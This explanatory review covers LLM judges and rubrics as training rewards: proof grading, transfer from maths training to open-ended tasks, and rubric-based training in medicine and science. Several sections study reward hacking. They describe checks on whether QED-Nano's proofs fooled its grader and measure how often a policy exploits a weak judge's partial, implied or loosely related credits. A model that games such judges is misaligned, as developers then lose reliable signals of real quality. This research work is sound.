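DeepSeek's judge could give only three grades, while olympiad examiners mark out of 7. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model does better with the finer scale. They had experts mark 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems, then compared ways of prompting a judge to reproduce those marks, without training any model. Each problem had its own marking scheme, which another model wrote from the official solutions. A scheme might give two points for spotting the key counting argument and cap the total at five if a certain lemma is flawed.

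The best combination, called ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 model the official solution and the marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median. Its marks were off by 0.93 points on average.

For a test closer to training, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 further problems, experts marked all 464, and each judge picked the proof it rated highest in every set of 16:

| Who picks the proof | Average expert mark of the chosen proofs (out of 7) |
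|---|---|
| A judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The experts themselves | 4.62 |

The right-or-wrong judge did little better than picking at random. It can't rank the proofs it accepts, and it rejects proofs that are nearly right. In an example from Ma and colleagues' ICLR 2026 poster, experts and ProofGrader both gave 6 out of 7 to a solution with one small arithmetic slip, while the right-or-wrong judge gave it 0.

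The difference between right-or-wrong and graded marks matters a lot under GRPO, which provides no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If four attempts at a hard problem all fail, a right-or-wrong judge gives each of them 0. A graded judge could give them 0, 1, 1 and 6, and training would then reinforce the attempt that scored 6.

The strength of the underlying model affected accuracy most, followed by the material given to the judge, chiefly the marking scheme. Without the scheme or the official solution, o3's average error when grading a proof once rose from 0.96 points to 1.68, mostly because it was too generous. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which the judges with and without this material differed most. They found that 80% were polished but fundamentally wrong, the kind of answer that sceptics fear most. One, an answer to a 2022 Putnam problem,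 got 7 points from the uninformed judge and 1 from the informed one. The uninformed judge was also 1.4 points more generous than the informed one on problems that o3 could not solve itself, and 0.9 points harsher on problems that it could.

### Training a small model on those marks

A policy trained against a judge can learn the judge's weaknesses, a risk that picking the best of 16 proofs doesn't test. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters this way, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. The paper used Ma and colleagues' marking schemes and grading prompt, but with a cheaper judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which read each proof once and without the official solution.

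Qu and colleagues chose their judge in a way worth copying. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so a judge that scores every proof two points too high does no harm. They therefore ignored such shifts and measured how accurately each candidate judge scored a proof relative to other proofs of the same problem. By that measure, GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as a model six times its size.

The policy first imitated proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained against the judge. These are its scores, in per cent, before any extra search:

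| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the first two tests, which consist of proofs. Reinforcement learning added nearly 12 points on one of them and almost nothing on the other, where the whole gain came from imitation. The third column is the most persuasive because its problems have final answers that can be checked against a key, without a judge. Training on a judge's marks for proofs raised that score too, although the policy had not trained on answer-only questions.

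Some of that rise may have come from the model finishing its responses more often, which would raise its score even if its reasoning had not improved. After the imitation stage, the model often rambled for hundreds of thousands of tokens without finishing, and reinforcement learning shortened its responses.

Qu and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most of them, though the model's grades were occasionally a little higher. They disagreed substantially on only one proof, a long calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models often try the same approach to that problem, so the team did not regard it as an attempt to fool the grader. These results are reassuring but limited, since only one person checked the grades, and only for a sample of the proofs.

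QED-Nano needed no human graders for its own training problems. But it depended indirectly on expert grading, because it imitated proofs from a model whose judge was trained on mathematicians' grades.

### What a judge of essays or software would lack

Four features of proofs helped, and other fields have them to different degrees.

Experts largely agree when they grade proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites about 90% agreement between graders in competitions that mark solutions simply right or wrong. Experts agree less on exact marks. In the paper's own set of 48 solutions with planted errors, two experts gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and came within a point of each other in 85%. Even so, the experts agreed with each other more than any of the 20 models tested agreed with them. Copy editors, by contrast, hardly agreed on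 which texts were slop. Software designers probably fall in between, since they can share a specification and still differ over how much flexibility is worth the drawbacks.

Graders agree about mathematics partly because they follow a marking scheme settled in advance. When Ma and colleagues gave their judge a different scheme from the one the experts had used, its accuracy fell. A shared scheme would also make essay graders more consistent, but it might still reward mediocre writing.

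A single fatal flaw is also enough to make a proof wrong, so a judge only has to look for one, and a proof of the right statement with no errors is correct. DeepSeek's automatic labelling depends on this, because it gives full marks to any proof in which repeated reading turns up no real fault. A judge that only looked for errors would also give full marks to an essay that is accurate, grammatical and relevant in every sentence but has nothing to say. Software can have fatal flaws too, such as a security hole, but a design without any can still be very hard to extend.

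The third advantage is that reported flaws are checkable, which makes the meta-verifier possible. Judges of proofs do need checking. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models and found an average balanced accuracy between 77% and 88%. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%.) Judges that passed a flawed proof often either repeated the bad step as if it were valid or silently supplied the missing argument and gave the proof credit for it. One of the paper's prompts makes use of the second habit by instructing the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was substantial.

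Some of an essay judge's criticisms can also be checked. Another model can look up a quotation or confirm that two paragraphs contradict each other. But if the criticism is that the opening is flat, a second judge can only add another opinion. The criticism that a software design will be hard to change is easier to test. A developer or an agent can try to make the change and see how much code it touches, though this takes far more work than rereading a line of algebra.

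Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean to audit an AI judge of proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) does this for judges of ordinary written proofs. It labels a written proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two match. The range of proofs that can be audited this way has grown quickly. Xena's *FLT* (2026) recounts how, in September 2026, an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

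Even this audit involves some judgement. Lean confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, calls for this step and for a search for hidden axioms. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an estimate from Xena that in about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Essays have no comparable audit. Software can have one where somebody has written a precise specification, but it covers only what the program does, not how well it is organised.

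### What carries over anyway

Several parts of the recipe don't depend on these advantages. Any judge can score work on a scale when its quality varies by degree, and any developer can choose a judge by how well it ranks answers to the same prompt. Repeated readings help when a judge's mistakes are partly random. Naik and colleagues combined 12 readings under eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight readings approved it, which raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9 points without retraining. An essay judge could use the same method, with one prompt for the argument and another for the evidence, though voting can't remove a preference that all the readings share.

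Retraining the judge on the policy's newest work also makes sense in any field, but without checkable faults, the labels have to come from people or from a stand-in such as published expert writing. The reward for honest self-assessment can also be used in other fields, but it teaches the policy something different there. A policy that can predict a proof judge's grade has mostly learned to recognise valid proofs, while one that can predict an essay judge's grade has learned that judge's taste, which may or may not be good.

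Judge-based training has had less success in the part of mathematics that resembles essay writing. QED-Nano's proofs were clear and well structured, but the evaluator noted a strong tendency to solve geometry problems by laborious calculation, and Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The length may partly reflect the argument, which draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Lean can certify the theorem whether or not people can read the proof, but a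 model learning to explain it would need a judge of exposition.

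## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Shangjian Yin and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, measured how much a model's answers to everyday requests improve after training on mathematics. They varied the prompts and the reward separately.

### Changing the prompts and the reward one at a time

Most of the runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with no separate training in following instructions. Each run uses the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts, which come from competition mathematics, from a collection of web questions mostly about science and engineering, or from ordinary chat, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

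The mathematics and web questions have reference answers, so a checker can supply the reward. For the web questions, a small language model compares each response with the reference answer, since the same answer can be written in many ways. The alternative is a reward model, which scores responses without a reference answer.

Yin and colleagues tested every model on problems with known answers, including MATH500 for mathematics and HumanEval for programming. They measured open-ended quality with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of user requests. A judge compares the model's response to each request with an older GPT-4 model's response. Both scores are win rates, and AlpacaEval's is corrected for length.

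| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
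| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

In mathematics, the model trained on chat prompts scored within a point of the one trained on competition problems with a checker, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. It also made fewer reasoning mistakes than the base model, so it had learned more than how to format its answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on. The model trained with the checker did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on recent AIME exams.

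The open-ended scores, by contrast, range from 29.9 to 61.2 on AlpacaEval. Replacing the checker with a reward model adds 4.4 points when the prompts are mathematics problems and 12.7 points when they are web questions. The gain on mathematics is small because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a user would care about, so training on the reward model's scores adds little. Keeping the reward model and changing the prompts from mathematics to chat adds 26.9 points. No run could pair a checker with chat prompts, because a request for hotel tips, for example, has no single correct answer to check against.

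A much larger supply of checkable questions didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model of the same size, was trained on 230,000 web questions with a checker and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on chat prompts with a reward model gave scores of 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, although the larger sets also meant more training steps. The flat result for checkers looks like the lower plateau that Toby Ord expects for unverifiable tasks, but the reward-model runs had not levelled off.

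*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends checkable training to more fields by having a language model compare free-form answers with a reference answer. It reports that the gains carry over to seven benchmarks outside the training data. The method still needs a reference answer, so it doesn't help with an essay that has none.

### Training on both

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. In the mixed runs, half the prompts were mathematics and half were chat, and the model kept its mathematics score while gaining most of the open-ended improvement. Using a checker instead of the reward model for the mathematics half raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. A repeat of the reward-model run with a different random seed scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 52.5 on AlpacaEval, so the MATH500 rise may be chance, but the AlpacaEval drop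 is less likely to be.

Training in sequence gave mixed results too. A model trained first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with a reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best of any 4-billion-parameter run, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2. The final Arena-Hard score was about 80 in either order. These models trained for twice as long as the others, so the extra training may explain part of their advantage in mathematics.

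By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports that mixing checkable rewards back in after training a policy against a judge "did not work". The pool contained too many problems that the model almost always solved or almost always missed. A policy learns very little from such problems, so this failure is weak evidence against mixing rewards in general.

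### Transfer, or learning to answer at all?

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval is transfer in the plain sense that training on mathematics improved answers to other requests. One way to express its size is as a share of the gain from direct training:

$$T = \frac{s_{\text{maths}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ is the open-ended score before training, $s_{\text{maths}}$ the score after training on mathematics with a checker, and $s_{\text{chat}}$ the score after training on chat with a reward model. Yin and colleagues repeated these runs on two other models, so the share can be worked out for all three:

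| Starting model | Test | Before | Mathematics, checker | Chat, reward model | Share ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
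| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |

The Llama model could already follow instructions before the experiment, and training on mathematics improved its open-ended answers very little. This suggests that much of the Qwen models' gain came from learning to produce a proper answer at all.

Other details fit that explanation. About a quarter of the 4B base model's responses on Arena-Hard hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. The timing also fits. The model reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through the mathematics prompts and gained only 2.7 points over the next ten, while the chat run gained 18.8 points over the same ten passes.

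Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar case with a larger model in *JudgeRLVR*. They first taught the model to follow instructions and reason at length, then trained it on mathematics with a checker. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 74.0 to 76.1, but its average on science, programming, logic, general knowledge and instruction-following fell from 74.5 to 73.7. The skill did not carry over even to these neighbouring fields, all of which have checkable answers.

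There are two reasons to be cautious about this reading. First, the Llama model gained only 3.2 points on MATH500 from its mathematics training, and Duo and colleagues' model gained only about 2 on its mathematics tests, so neither had much new skill to carry over. Second, if the base model had only needed to see what an answer looks like, training it to imitate 5,000 sample conversations should have helped, but when Yin and colleagues tried this, the model scored only 2.6 on AlpacaEval. However, the same training cut its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2, so the samples may have been bad training material.

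A developer today would probably see transfer closer to the Llama figures than the Qwen ones, because commercial models have already learned how to answer and can't gain from learning it again.

### What the open-ended scores measure

The chat run's lead could partly reflect judges' bias towards longer answers. Arena-Hard's correction for length and formatting lowers the chat run's score from 79.4 to 77.0 and the mathematics run's from 64.2 to 62.8, so these two factors explain about one point of the 15-point gap. The correction doesn't cover tone, flattery or false confidence, which the reward model and the judge might both score highly.

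The judge for the main scores was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older open model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same tests, the chat run's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics run's fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The order stayed the same, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on a single judge, but the size of the transfer does. Gemini didn't grade the base model, but a win rate can't be below zero, so mathematics training added at most 8.9 points under Gemini's grading, compared with 25.6 under Qwen's.

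No people graded these answers, so the chat run may have trained the model to write in a way that language models, including these two, tend to score highly.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rubrics, because no run used one. The requests were short, each calling for one response with no follow-up, and the policy could write at most 3,072 tokens during training. Research reports and large programs require planning and consistency over much longer work, so practice at long proofs might help more with them than it does with hotel tips.

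### From rubrics back to reasoning

Skill seems to transfer more easily in the other direction, from judged tasks to checkable ones. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they used a language model to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered without seeing the source passage, while the judge could read both the passage and the rubric.

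On new questions of the same kind, the policy's average rubric score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A model that had merely imitated sample answers reached 41.8%. Bhattarai and colleagues then tried four benchmarks with answer keys that had nothing to do with the documents:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
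| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder selection from GPQA) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

They attribute this to habits carrying over rather than facts. A policy rewarded for using precise terms, stating limits and justifying its steps may keep doing so on unfamiliar problems.

The gains in mathematics are small, and the gains in science are less impressive than they look. GPQA questions have four options, and the untrained model scored at the 25% level expected from guessing. It may have been failing to settle on an answer, and training could have fixed that without making it better at science. The improvement on the Diamond set is only 16 questions out of 198. Bhattarai and colleagues trained one model once. They also didn't run the imitation model on these four tests, so they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from the effect of reading about science.

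The same judge supplied the reward and graded the answers to the new questions, which can exaggerate the gain. In one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, a rubric-trained policy improved from 0.756 to 0.795 when scored by the judge it had trained against. When a different judge scored fresh responses, the improvement was from 0.772 to 0.795, a little over half as much. GSM8K and GPQA are scored against answer keys, which avoids this problem, so Bhattarai and colleagues' transfer results on them are better evidence than their much larger gain in rubric score.

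### Does skill at judging carry over?

Training on mathematics might make a model a good judge of essays even if it doesn't make it a good essayist. Judging is easy to turn into a checkable task. A developer shows the model two answers on any subject, one of which is known to be better, and rewards it for picking that one.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains judges this way. The judge first learns from 707 examples of written reasoning, then practises on pairs of answers with known preferences. With fewer than 10,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 86.5% to 90.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The training pairs covered general requests, though, so the result can't show whether skill at judging mathematics carries over to other tasks.

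A side experiment by Huang and colleagues comes a little closer to testing this. They began training one judge on 1,000 random examples and another on the 1,000 with the longest reasoning, which were often about mathematics or code. The second judge did slightly worse overall (74.2% against 75.4%), which they attribute to a lack of variety in its examples. Their breakdown doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the second judge got better at judging chat and worse at judging reasoning.

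The most direct test is in an appendix. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one judge on 2,500 mathematics problems and another on 2,500 chat requests. In the mathematics pairs, the worse answer had the wrong final result. Both judges learned to write a plan for the evaluation, carry it out and then give a verdict. These are their scores on RewardBench, next to the published scores of the untrained model:

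| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Trained on mathematics | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| Trained on chat | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

Training the judge on mathematics improved it about three quarters as much on hard chat as direct training did, and about four fifths as much on safety. This is far more transfer than the Llama policy showed. Much of it may come from learning to plan and reason before giving a verdict, which is useful for any kind of answer. A judge trained on mathematics to give verdicts without written reasoning scored 86.2% overall, compared with 90.5% for the one that reasoned and 84.0% for the untrained model.

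Unfortunately, a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tested judges on two further collections of pairs. In one, a checker had settled which answer was correct. The other held about 10,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Saha and colleagues' full judge and J1 itself had both trained on a mixture of mathematics and chat:

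| Judge (70 billion parameters) | RewardBench | Correctness pairs | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.4 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Saha and colleagues' judge | 93.8 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| J1 | 93.3 | 72.9 | 66.3 |

The training made both judges better at spotting the correct answer but didn't change how often they agreed with users. The way the chat pairs were built may explain this. The worse answer in each pair was a response to a garbled version of the request, so the judge could learn to notice answers that don't address the request. Chatbot Arena users often have to choose between two answers that both do. A shortage of chat data can't be the reason, because chat made up most of the training data.

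One weakness of this result is that there may have been little room to improve. People disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can predict their votes, and the best model in Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison reached only 68.3%. A smaller J1 judge did improve, however, from 56.4% to 60.3%.

*JudgePanel* (2026) found a similar split when it compared Think-J with an ordinary Llama model more than twice its size. Think-J scored 6 points higher on RewardBench but 1.5 points lower on the collection that Whitehouse and colleagues used.

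Judging skill can be narrow within mathematics as well. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a judge better at grading proofs but no more precise on problems with a final answer. Small corrections to a judge also transfer poorly. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) adjusts a judge's ratings to match human ratings. In a preliminary test, an adjustment learned on one set of ratings had an average error of 0.85 on other sets, compared with 0.47 when the adjustment was learned on the same set. Results depended heavily on the criterion. An adjustment for the fluency of summaries worked almost perfectly for their consistency, while adjustments learned from general chat made several ratings of summaries worse.

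Learning to judge answers can also make a model better at producing them. Duo and colleagues trained a model to mark mathematics solutions right or wrong before training it to solve problems. It beat a model trained only to solve problems, for the same total number of steps, by 3.7 points on mathematics and 4.5 points on tests from other fields. Learning to mark solutions therefore carried over to other fields, which learning only to solve them had not done, but the tests in those fields also had checkable answers.

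Together, these experiments suggest that a judge trained on mathematics learns to reason before it decides and to find errors, and that both skills help on other kinds of tasks. There is no good evidence yet that it learns to tell which of two error-free essays is better.

### An experiment that would measure transfer

A better experiment on policies would begin with a model that already follows instructions, and would include a control run that rewards any complete answer, right or wrong:

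| Run | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Mathematics | Any complete answer in the right format |
| Checkable training | Mathematics | Correct final answer |
| Direct training | Open-ended work | A judge with a rubric |

Transfer would then be the second run's gain over the control divided by the third run's gain over the control. Using the control as the baseline removes the effect of the model learning to finish its answers. If the third run, which trains directly, shows no gain over the control, the ratio is meaningless and the researchers have found a problem with their judge.

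The grades should come from experts who don't know which model wrote which answer, and some of the tasks should be long. Small effects take many comparisons to detect. If one model's work wins 52.5% of comparisons with another's, researchers need about 3,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of telling this from an even split. An AI judge could make most of these comparisons if it wasn't used in training and experts checked a large enough sample of its verdicts.

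The models also need to be tested under equal conditions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran published models under standard settings and found that some scores on a mathematics exam differed from the reported ones by 6 to 8 points. They recommend giving every model the same number of attempts, reporting the variation between runs, screening for test questions that the model saw in training, and counting how often it declines to answer. The last count matters because reinforcement learning can make a model attempt more questions. On one factual test, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. A model can therefore score higher because it guesses more often, and an essay judge might mistake confident guesses for quality.

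To test whether judging skill carries over, researchers could train one judge only on mathematics and another on open-ended work graded by experts, keep a third copy untrained, and measure how often each agrees with experts on new essays. They would then need to train three identical copies of a policy, each rewarded by a different judge, because agreement on a fixed set of essays doesn't show whether a judge stays reliable in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges by how well they work as rewards, but it measures quality with a stronger judge instead of a panel of experts.

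## Training against rubrics in medicine and science: real and false gains

Rubrics suit medicine and science better than most open-ended fields, because a good answer about a drug or a chemical reaction contains facts that a judge can look for, even when no program can grade the whole answer. If training against rubrics produced only false gains here, it would probably not produce real gains on essays either.

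### What a rubric adds to a judge's opinion

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model without instruction training, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One question in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because a rapid correction is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven criteria, which in shortened form are:

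| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the total need | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
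| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | −1 |

Every criterion, including the pitfall, concerns something the answer should contain. An answer could therefore satisfy all seven and get full marks while also recommending a dangerous drug.

The most successful version of the method has the judge read the rubric and then give one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains (not percentage points) of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that rates answers without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than criteria written for each question.

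A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
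| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the total improvement. Turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2 points. The model-written rubrics did as well as the human-written ones, which suggests that experts who supply good reference answers may not have to write the criteria themselves.

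GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the gain there may partly reflect that model's grading biases. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on science questions, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge. Small models are poor at writing verdicts, so the researchers used GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses to train a simple classifier that reads the verdict from the judge's internal activations. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, which is about ten more questions out of 198.

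Members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the trained model's answer in 72 pairs, and in 13 they called a tie or were unsure. This is good evidence that people can see the improvement, although the team was judging its own work. Both studies also started from base models, and experiments on transfer suggest that such models gain a great deal just from learning to give a complete answer.

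### When the judge gives credit too easily

To separate real gains from false ones, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions, on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the answers against the same rubrics the judge had used. The model being trained never received the panel's grades.

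Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They call the share of these that the panel rejects the exploitation rate:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 200, and the panel unanimously rejects a weight of 80, the exploitation rate is 40%. The rate is a cautious estimate because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member agrees with the judge.

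Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rate of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the total reward was false, because it counts only new credits. It can rise because the policy finds more of the judge's weaknesses or because genuine improvements run out. Both the panel's scores and HealthBench show that the early gains were real. In medicine, the panel's average score under the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores followed a similar course:

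| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By these measures, the policy improved overall even with the weak judge. The reward kept rising after quality had peaked, but quality then fell by much less than it had risen.

The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Though only about five points less accurate than the strong judge, the weak judge was exploited far more, granting about seven times as many false credits.

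### Three kinds of judging error

To find out how the judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose 53,447 false credits and sorted the diagnoses into three groups. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate them:

| Error | Share | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The answer gives the dose but not the four-hour period |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer advises caution, and the judge credits it with explaining the partial dose |
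| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | The answer discusses acidosis in general, and the judge credits it with the calculation |

The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both fields. The strong judge makes the same kinds of mistake as the other judge, but less often. The instructions already required the judge to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part, so firmer wording may not help much. Splitting each compound criterion into separate ones should remove some of the errors in the first row, but the judge would still have to distinguish stated facts from implied ones.

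### A warning sign from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping, and found one in the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

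$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and rubric})\big]$$

The researchers call $\Delta$, which is averaged over tokens, the self-internalization gap. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is about −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

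The comparison works because answers written with the rubric in view already meet its standard. In medicine, the panel gave them 0.75 before any training, about twice the highest score the weak judge's policy reached without seeing the rubric. Many criteria state the facts they ask for, so this score doesn't show that the policy already knew the medicine.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. In each run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's reward was highest at or near the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but the benefit would have been modest in the medical runs with the weak judge, where the panel's final score was less than 2 points out of 100 below its peak.

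This warning sign can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how close the policy has come to the answers the rubric specifies. Under the strong judge, this measure kept improving until the end of training.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Judge errors and rubric omissions need different remedies, because a more accurate judge only follows an incomplete rubric more closely.

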